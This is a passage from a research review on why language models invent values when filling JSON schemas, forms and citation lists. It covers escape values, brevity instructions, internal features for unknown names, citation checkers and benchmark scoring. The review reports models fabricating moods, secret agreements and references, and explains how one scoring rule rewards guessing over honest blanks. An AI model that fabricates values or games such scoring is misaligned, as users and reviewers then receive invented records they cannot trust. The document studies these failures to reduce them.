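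The scoring may also hide some cases in which a model accepted a false assumption. Jung and Gonen count an answer as abstaining if it declines to give a date, even if it implies that the thing exists. A reply like "the festival has no recorded founding date" would count, although the festival is invented. Low rates for dates and places therefore don't prove that the model rejected the assumption.

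Even when a model abstains, its answer can contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 such answers and found false or invented details about related subjects in 17% of them. Their results on made-up subjects probably apply to obscure real ones too. Models that abstained more often on made-up subjects also tended to abstain more on rare real ones (a correlation of 0.76), but the correlation with common ones was much weaker (0.32).

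This explanation applies less directly to Usman's experiment. Usman asked the same question in prose and in the form, so the question carried the same assumptions in both. The form's fields could still add assumptions of their own, because a space for a representative reaction implies that there were reactions. Comparing a field called `customer_sentiment` with one called `customer_sentiment_if_expressed`, with the same type and permitted values, would be one way to test this.

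### Formats that leave no room to object

Correcting a mistaken question usually requires explaining what is wrong with it. A format that allows only a few words, or one value from a list, may leave no room for an explanation. If the model must still respond, it can only give an answer that fits the format.

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of demands for brevity in *Phare*, a set of safety tests from the company Giskard. They took false stories from satirical websites and other unreliable sources and asked models questions that treated the stories as true. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. In its answer, one model described a secret agreement, with a code name, between the French president and the Italian prime minister.

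The researchers varied only the general instructions before the question, which were either neutral or asked for a brief answer. Asking for brevity significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and lowered their scores by up to 20%. They used several wordings of each kind of instruction, so one unusual phrase is unlikely to explain the result.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) argues that a good rebuttal needs space to identify the false assumption and correct it, so a model that has to be brief must choose between a short invention and an unhelpful refusal. This is plausible for a complicated story, but a shortage of space can't be the whole explanation, because an honest answer can be shorter than an invented one. "No such plan exists" and "I don't know" are both shorter than an account of a secret agreement.

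The demand for brevity may instead suggest that the person wants an answer and no discussion, which would support the explanation based on compliance. Or these models may do worse when they write less before settling on an answer. Le Jeune and colleagues tested only models without a separate reasoning step, so newer models that reason first might be less affected.

Some of the wrong answers may not be fabrications. The team deliberately chose sources that models might have seen in training, and a model that repeats a satirical story it learned has a source, though a bad one. Their measure of resistance to misinformation doesn't separate these answers from newly invented details.

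Other studies found more errors in longer texts. GPT-4o's biographies became less accurate as they got longer, and the post-trained models in Naboulsi's study invented citations in more of their answers when asked to write at greater length. These results are compatible with the finding that demands for brevity can increase errors, because length and room to object affect different parts of the formula $(n-k)\,q$. A longer biography has more slots $n$. A demand for brevity on a single question leaves $n$ about the same, but it gives the model less room to object and so may raise $q$, the probability that the model fills a slot it has no answer for.

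Phare also includes a case in which the model had room to object but often didn't. The researchers asked for an action that required a tool and left out one of the values the tool needed. In Dora's example, a tool needs a first name, a surname and an age, but the user gives only the names. The model can ask for the age. Yet models tended to make up the missing value, and leaving one out lowered accuracy more than any other change Le Jeune and colleagues made to the tool requests.

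A closed list without an escape value is the strictest version of the problem, because the model can't write "unknown". This explanation fits GPT-5.5 better than the other explanations do, because GPT-5.5 invented a mood only when the list had no escape value, and it used the free-text quotation field to object. The explanation doesn't fit the small open models, which left the escape value unused in the fields Usman counted, even when constrained decoding guaranteed it was available. Something else must make them choose a concrete value.

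### Internal signals for known and unknown names

The experiments described so far cover only what models write. Examining a model's internals could show whether it fills a slot because it fails to detect that information is missing, or whether it detects the gap and fills the slot anyway.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

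Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One responded to "LeBron James", for example, and another to "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist. The features worked across all four subjects and were clearest in the middle layers of the model.

The researchers then changed the strength of these features to see whether they affected the answers. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about such names, and removing that feature's influence sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

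The feature for unknown names seems to work partly by interfering with recall. When a model answers a question about a person, some of its components pick out facts linked to the name and carry them to the point where it writes the answer. The feature reduces how much these components attend to the name.

The features came from the base model but also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that pretraining produces a signal for unfamiliar names and that post-training teaches the model to decline when the signal is strong. If so, a model could fabricate because the signal is wrong or because something else in the request outweighs it.

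Naboulsi found a related signal for citations in the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A simple classifier read this activity at the point where the model wrote each reference. Given one invented and one real citation, the classifier picked out the invented one 89% of the time on questions it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in question difficulty explained almost none of this result. But a classifier trained on true and false statements in general did no better than chance on citations. Naboulsi cautions that a readable signal doesn't mean the model knows a reference is fake.

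No published study seems to have examined the features for known and unknown names while a model fills in a schema. Ferrando and colleagues used plain questions, and Naboulsi's references appeared in ordinary text. Usman's missing replies are a different kind of gap, because the model lacks part of a document rather than knowledge about a name, so the same features might not respond to that gap.

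The simplest experiment would be to ask a model about the same unknown people in prose and in a form, and measure the feature for unknown names just before the model writes each value. If the feature were equally active in both but the model declined only in prose, the form would be overriding the signal, which would fit the explanations based on compliance and lack of room. If the feature were weaker in the form, the format would be affecting whether the model detects that the name is unknown. Researchers could then strengthen the feature while the model fills in the form, to test whether that is enough to make it choose an escape value.

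## Ways to let a model leave a slot empty

A developer can permit blanks by choosing a format that accepts them, tell the model when to leave one, and score or train the model so that an honest blank does better than a guess. Permission alone was enough for GPT-5.5, but Usman's small open models seldom reported insufficient evidence when permitted to, even when constrained decoding made that value a legal choice. A model told to leave a blank in a form that doesn't accept one has to disobey the instruction or break the format.

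### One field, rewritten in steps

The sentiment field from the support ticket shows what each change to a schema can and can't do. The original version looks roughly like this:

```
"properties": {
  "customer_sentiment": {"enum": ["satisfied", "neutral", "frustrated"]}
},
"required": ["customer_sentiment"]
```

If the call has no transcript, the model must either invent a mood or break the format. Making the field optional would allow an honest record, but then nobody could tell whether the model had looked for a mood and found none or had just skipped the field. It is clearer to keep the field required and add an escape value:

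```
"customer_sentiment": {"enum": ["satisfied", "neutral", "frustrated",
                                "insufficient_evidence"]}
```

The model may still ignore the new value, "insufficient_evidence". The value also doesn't distinguish a call that nobody transcribed from a transcript too garbled to interpret, so someone reading the record can't tell whether the call still needs to be transcribed. A chart of customer moods may also display the value as a fourth mood unless a programmer excludes it.

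A status field separates the reason for a blank from the value itself:

```
"sentiment_status": {"enum": ["found", "not_expressed",
                              "source_missing", "unclear"]},
"customer_sentiment": {"enum": ["satisfied", "neutral", "frustrated", null]}
```

When the status field comes first, the model has to report on the evidence before it picks a mood. The two fields have 16 possible combinations, but only six are valid: "found" with any of the three moods, and each other status with null. A few lines of code can reject the other ten, such as "source_missing" with "frustrated". That code can't catch a model that writes "found" and then invents a mood, because the combination is valid.

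The last version adds a passage from the source:

```
"sentiment_quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
```

If the model must quote the words that support its sentiment label, a program can search the ticket for them and empty the sentiment field if they aren't there. The search will catch invented quotations, but a model could still invent a mood and quote real words that don't support it. For example, the ticket records three prior contacts, so a model could quote that line as evidence of frustration and pass the check. The rule can also remove good answers. If a customer becomes annoyed gradually over a long call, there may be no single sentence to quote.

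Each version also makes the schema larger, which can be a problem in strict modes. When Ferguson and colleagues put their 31-field résumé schema in the prompt, models returned valid records in 26 of 42 attempts, but the strict modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected the schema. It therefore makes sense to save status fields and quotations for slots where an invented value would do real harm.

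### Which models use an escape value

No one seems to have compared all four versions, but Usman tested forms like the first two. In the second form, the closed lists accepted "insufficient evidence" and the other fields accepted null. The table shows how often, in percent, each model fabricated something about the posts with no visible replies.

| Model | No escape value | With escape values |
|---|---|---|
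| Six open models, 0.8B to 8B | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 100 | 98 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 100 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 0 |

The escape value cut GPT-5.5's fabrication rate from 100% to 0%, and it did the same on the support tickets. Eight of the open models almost always ignored the escape value, but Gemma 4 26B avoided fabrication in 40% of trials, so Usman's claim that the open models all ignore it is too strong.

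Surprisingly, adding an escape value made Haiku fabricate more often. It refused every form that had no escape value, but it invented something in 58% of the forms that had one, about as often as in prose (55%). Perhaps the form without an escape value was so plainly impossible to fill in truthfully that it drew attention to the missing replies, while the form with one looked like routine work. A developer who adds an escape value should test the form again with the same model.

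Across the thirteen models, the average rate falls from 85% without escape values to 77% with them. GPT-5.5 accounts for the whole fall, since the average for the other twelve is 84% either way.

Usman recommends a program that scans schemas and flags every required field whose fixed list of options has no escape value. This would take little effort and would have caught the form that led GPT-5.5 to fabricate. Usman's claim that it would have caught every case of 100% fabrication in the study is too strong, because six open models also reached 100% on the form that the program would approve.

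### Refusals that break the program

Haiku and Opus were honest when they refused to fill in the posts form, but software that expects JSON can't tell a refusal from a crash. In Usman's experiment with the posts, only GPT-5.5 with escape values never fabricated anything or broke the format.

Haiku and Sonnet refused all 20 support tickets in prose. Opus more usefully returned JSON in its own layout, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. The record fails validation because it lacks the required fields, but a program can read the reason, log it, and send the ticket to someone who can find the recording.

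Usman suggests training other models to do this. A developer can get much of the benefit without training by writing a schema that accepts either the completed form or a short error record, using JSON Schema's `anyOf` keyword. The error record suits a document that is entirely unusable. If the document has only one gap, an escape value in the affected field is better, because an error record would discard the fields the model could have filled correctly.

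### Telling the model to leave a blank

Usman also tested instructing models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. When models answered in prose, under an earlier wording of the task, the instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. When they had to use the form and it had no escape value, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models: GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it entered null everywhere, although the form didn't allow this. Opus resisted fabricating with or without the instruction.

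These figures come from only 10 trials per model. A model that fabricates in all 10 could still have a true rate as low as about 72%, so Usman could have missed a modest benefit from the instruction. The schema also left models no way to follow the instruction and still produce a valid record. Adding an escape value would fix that, but Usman reports no trial that combined the two. The combination would probably help some models, since Kim and Jung's instruction to abstain sharply reduced Gemini 3 Flash's wrong choices when the prompt also gave it a way to abstain.

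There is much more data on citations. One of Naboulsi's four prompts told the model to say so plainly, instead of guessing, if it wasn't certain a source existed. With this prompt, 31.9% of answers contained a citation, compared with 67.7% with the question alone. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one invented citation, for base and post-trained models combined.

| The question concerns | Question alone | With permission to be unsure |
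|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16 | 11 |
| A real but obscure work | 29 | 8 |
| A work that doesn't exist | 55 | 14 |

The largest fall is for works that don't exist. (Naboulsi writes that it is for obscure works, but the results table shows otherwise.) The rates fell by about three quarters for obscure and non-existent works but by less than a third for famous ones. They should have fallen by similar proportions if the models had just cited less often across the board. Naboulsi's coefficients show the same pattern for post-trained models alone. The odds of an invented citation fell to about two thirds of their former level for well-known works, a ninth for obscure works, and an eleventh for non-existent ones. So these models apparently had at least a rough signal of when they were likely to be inventing a source.

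The exact figures are less certain than those for Naboulsi's other prompts. The benefit varied widely between models, and the relationship between the checking model's verdicts and how much it had searched was most unusual for this prompt. More importantly, Naboulsi put the permission after a plain question and didn't combine it with the request for at least two citations. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether permission still works when the user also asks for a fixed number of references.

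### Instructions inside the schema

Developers can also write instructions into the schema, because JSON Schema allows a description for every field. A description might say "use null if the customer's words are not available". *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) tested how much such text influences models.

Lin asked ten model set-ups to sort 48 short workplace messages into four types of argument, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The types had made-up names like "tomil" and "varek", so a model could do the task only by reading the definitions. Lin then moved the same definitions between the system prompt, the user's message and the schema descriptions, and ran each version five times.

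For most set-ups, the schema descriptions worked about as well as the system prompt. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did 12.5 and 11.3 points worse with the schema. Those gaps are only five or six messages out of 48, so their size is uncertain, though they were stable when Lin repeated the runs.

Lin also put correct definitions in the system prompt and swapped definitions in the schema. Accuracy fell from 100% to 73% for GPT-5.5 without reasoning and from 52.5% to 7% for Haiku 4.5, but by only 3 points for GPT-4.1. Random guessing would score about 25%, so Haiku was evidently following the wrong definitions in the schema.

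Every message in Lin's test had a right answer, so the experiment measures whether models obey field descriptions, not whether they fabricate. The results do suggest putting the rule about blanks in the system prompt and checking that no field description contradicts it. A description such as "the customer's overall mood" could work against an instruction not to infer a mood. But Lin's results can't be used to predict which models will fill in an impossible form. Haiku followed the schema's text more than any other model in Lin's test, yet it refused all of Usman's forms that had no escape value.

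### Writing before filling the form

Lin's largest gains came from adding a required text field for reasoning before the answer. With the definitions in the schema, the field raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in every set-up that had room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 82% to 99% even though it was already using medium reasoning, so the field helped in a way that the model's separate thinking hadn't.

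In a support-ticket form, a reasoning field placed before the sentiment field would let the model note that the transcript is missing. But if the closed list of sentiments has no escape value, such as "unknown", the model must still choose a sentiment, and models sometimes adjust their reasoning to fit the listed options. The form therefore needs an escape value even if it has a reasoning field.

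A developer could also use two separate requests, first asking for a prose answer and then asking the model to fill in the form from that answer. This should work for GPT-5.5, which was nearly always honest in prose, as long as the form can record what the prose said. It wouldn't work for Sonnet 4.6, which usually described the unseen crowd in prose too and would then fill in the form from that invented description. An extra step can also add errors. In Asgari and colleagues' study of clinical notes, the method that first extracted a list of facts produced the most hallucinations. No published test seems to compare one request with two on inputs that lack the answer.

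### Placeholders and the person who fills them

In a letter or a résumé, a marker such as "[employer name]" usually works better than an empty space, because it shows the reader what is missing and where it goes. It also lets the model fill out the layout without inventing anything.

The risk is that nobody replaces the marker, as happened with two of the conference references that Ansari classified. An unfilled placeholder is embarrassing but far easier to notice than a plausible false name. Software can search for the markers and block the document from being sent or printed until none remain.

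*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) describes a product that requires a person to complete the gaps. The product collects public data on how batteries age, and its language models fill in facts such as a battery's chemistry, capacity and test temperature. Each doubtful field appears on a review screen with the proposed value, the supporting passage, its source, and a confidence score. The reviewer must confirm or edit the entries and tick a declaration before exporting the record.

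A tick doesn't prove that the reviewer looked closely, and even after Takano corrected Claude's résumés by hand, most still contained unsupported claims. Review probably works better when the reviewer checks a few marked gaps than when they have to search a finished page for fabrications.

### A source passage for every value

BatteryLake also uses the quotation rule from the last version of the schema. The facts it needs are scattered over web pages, documentation and papers, and a model could easily guess many of them. It might infer a battery's chemistry from the name of the dataset, for example. The instructions forbid this, and the software works in this order:

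1. The model reads the dataset's own web page and proposes a value for each field, with an exact quotation. If the page doesn't give the fact, the model enters "not stated".
2. A program searches the page for each quotation and deletes any value whose quotation isn't there.
3. The model looks in the accompanying paper for the fields that are still empty or doubtful. If the two sources disagree, the reviewer sees both.
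4. Values with a confidence score above a threshold go through automatically, and the reviewer handles the rest.

The threshold controls how much work goes to people. If the software accepts a share $c$ of the fields automatically, and a share $r$ of those are wrong, then the share of all fields that ends up wrong is

$$r \times c,$$

assuming that the reviewer makes no mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 fields. A loose threshold might accept 800 with an error rate of 3%, which leaves 24 wrong values and 200 fields to review. A strict one might accept 500 with an error rate of 1%, leaving 5 wrong values and 500 to review. Zhu and colleagues set stricter thresholds for important fields such as chemistry.

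The design is sensible, but Zhu and colleagues report no error or fabrication rates for it, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. The search confirms that a passage exists but not that it supports the value. The calculation also works only if confidence scores track accuracy, and a model may be confident about a value it has invented.

A strict rule about evidence could make a program discard many correct values. A second benchmark called *ExtractBench*, which Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues published in July 2026, asks systems to mark where on the page they found each value. The best system scored 95.6% for the values but only 46.4% when it also had to mark the right words. It scored 84.9% for naming the right page. The researchers checked locations on only some of the documents, and quoting a passage may be easier than drawing a box around it. Still, a program that discarded every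 value without an exact location might lose around half the correct ones, while one that required only the right page would lose far fewer.

### References: fetching, checking and repeating

For references, a developer can often avoid having the model fill the slots. Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, a tool that takes an identifier such as a DOI, fetches the publisher's record of the paper, and returns it as a finished BibTeX entry. The model first writes an entry using web search, then revises it against that record.

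Revising the entries with the tool raised the share of correct fields from 83.6% to 91.5% and the share of entries with no errors from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision rarely made correct details wrong (0.8%). This happened more often (4.8%) when the model searched and used the tool in a single step, so keeping the two steps separate seems better.

The real gain may be somewhat smaller, because Rao and Callison-Burch also used clibib to build much of their answer key. They checked the key against other databases where they could, but had none for materials science. Clibib also misses some records. While they were building the key, it returned a usable entry for 84% of the versions they looked up overall, but only 49% in medicine. When a lookup fails, the software should leave the reference out or mark it for checking rather than rely on the model's memory.

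Checking finished references against databases can be unreliable. Naboulsi's software looked up each citation in several databases, and its verdicts matched manual labels for only 23 of 50 citations. Adding a language model with web search raised this to 48. However, 44 of the 50 citations were real, so a checker that approved every citation would have matched 44 labels.

On a harder second sample of 150 citations, chosen to include more fabrications, the full system caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. If those figures held for a list of 100 references, 40 of them fabricated, deleting every flagged reference would remove 31 fabrications and 9 real papers. The remaining 60 references would include 9 fabrications, so the fabricated share would fall from 40% to 15%.

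An automatic checker can also change over time. Partway through Naboulsi's run, the share of citations that the checking model labeled as fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of material had hardly changed. The share stayed there even after the model resumed searching as much as before. Anyone who relies on such a checker should regularly retest it on a set of references with known answers.

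Asking the same question several times is simpler, since it needs no database. In Naser's experiment, references that appeared in at least two of three answers were about three times as likely to have a confirmed match as those that appeared once. But more than a quarter of those that appeared once were also confirmed, so keeping only the repeated references discards real papers.

Agreement across repeated tries is much weaker evidence when the model chooses from a closed list. A model that picks at random among three moods will give the same mood at least twice in three tries 78% of the time. A model that tends to default to one mood will repeat it even more often. Comparing models from different companies is a better test because related systems tend to share mistakes. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison when they built their answer key.

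### How tests and training treat a blank

The two benchmarks named ExtractBench treat blanks differently. The February one, by Ferguson and colleagues, can distinguish nulls, missing fields and invented values, but its main results combine all errors into one pass rate, so they don't show which models invent values and which leave them out.

Zhang and colleagues' July benchmark treats a missing field as a null. It scores single fields as follows:

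| The document has | The system returns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A value | The same value | Correct |
| A value | A different value or a blank | Wrong |
| No value | A blank | Correct |
| No value | Any value | Wrong |

The test gives full credit for a correct blank, unlike most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. Its instructions also tell models to use null for anything the document doesn't contain.

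It still encourages some guessing, because an invented value costs no more than a wrongly empty field. If a system thinks that its best guess is right with probability $p$ and that the field is really blank with probability $b$, it scores better by guessing whenever

$$p > b.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, it should guess, even though the guess will be wrong 70% of the time. If it can see a handwritten number but can't read it, $b$ is zero and any guess is worth making. Penalizing wrong values more heavily would fix this. Refusing a whole document also scores zero, so a system that answers like Haiku would do worse than one that fills in the clear fields and invents the rest.

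(Zhang and colleagues' own product, LlamaExtract, ranks first on their benchmark. That is a reason for caution about the ranking, though the scoring rules apply to every system equally.)

Training can use the same kind of score as a reward. The reward must credit a blank only when leaving it is right, since a model rewarded for every blank would learn to leave everything empty. The best evidence here comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied biographies and similar texts. Training on both long and short answers made Mistral-7B much more likely to express uncertainty in long texts than examples in the prompt did. But its long texts still included no warning about more than half of the facts outside its knowledge, and its short answers expressed uncertainty less often than they did with prompt examples. Training for abstention in one format may therefore not carry over to another, and no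 one seems to have tested this for JSON forms.

### What blanks lose

A model can leave a slot blank even when it had the information or could have found it. A clinician may need the drug dose that a cautious system left out, and a database full of nulls is of little use. Usman included posts with real replies to catch models that answered "insufficient evidence" too readily, but did not report how often they made this mistake.

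Naboulsi's results give a rough estimate of how permission to be unsure affects citations. When models were given only the question, about 34% of answers contained an invented citation and another 34% cited sources without any that Naboulsi counted as fabricated. With permission to be unsure, these shares fell to about 11% and 21%. The permission removed roughly 22 answers with invented citations in every 100, along with 13 that had seemed sound. Among the answers that still cited something, the share with an invented citation fell from about half to 35%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the reader. A lawyer would probably accept the loss of some sound answers, but someone who plans to check every reference might prefer the longer list.

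Wrongly empty fields can outnumber invented ones. In Rao and Callison-Burch's BibTeX entries, before clibib corrected them, the models had left out 5.6 times as many fields as they had invented. At that ratio, the omissions do more total harm unless an invented value is at least 5.6 times as harmful as a missing one. An invented page number may not be that much worse than a missing one, but an invented drug allergy almost certainly is, although a missing allergy is dangerous too.

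A model can leave out fewer fields without inventing more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out the most fields (13.8%) and GPT-5 invented the most (2.2%), but Gemini 3 Flash had lower rates of both errors than either model, perhaps because it used search better. In Asgari and colleagues' clinical notes, serious omissions fell after the team let the model drop empty sections, though they also changed other parts of the prompt.

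Blanks are also easier to recheck than invented values, because a program can list them. Zhang and colleagues rechecked blanks when they prepared the answer key for scanned forms. Up to five systems read each form, and a field left empty counted as a vote for null. If most systems left a field empty but one found a value, another model had to look at the page before deciding. A person then reviewed the result. A company could do this on a smaller scale by sending only the empty fields to a second model, and only the disagreements to a person.
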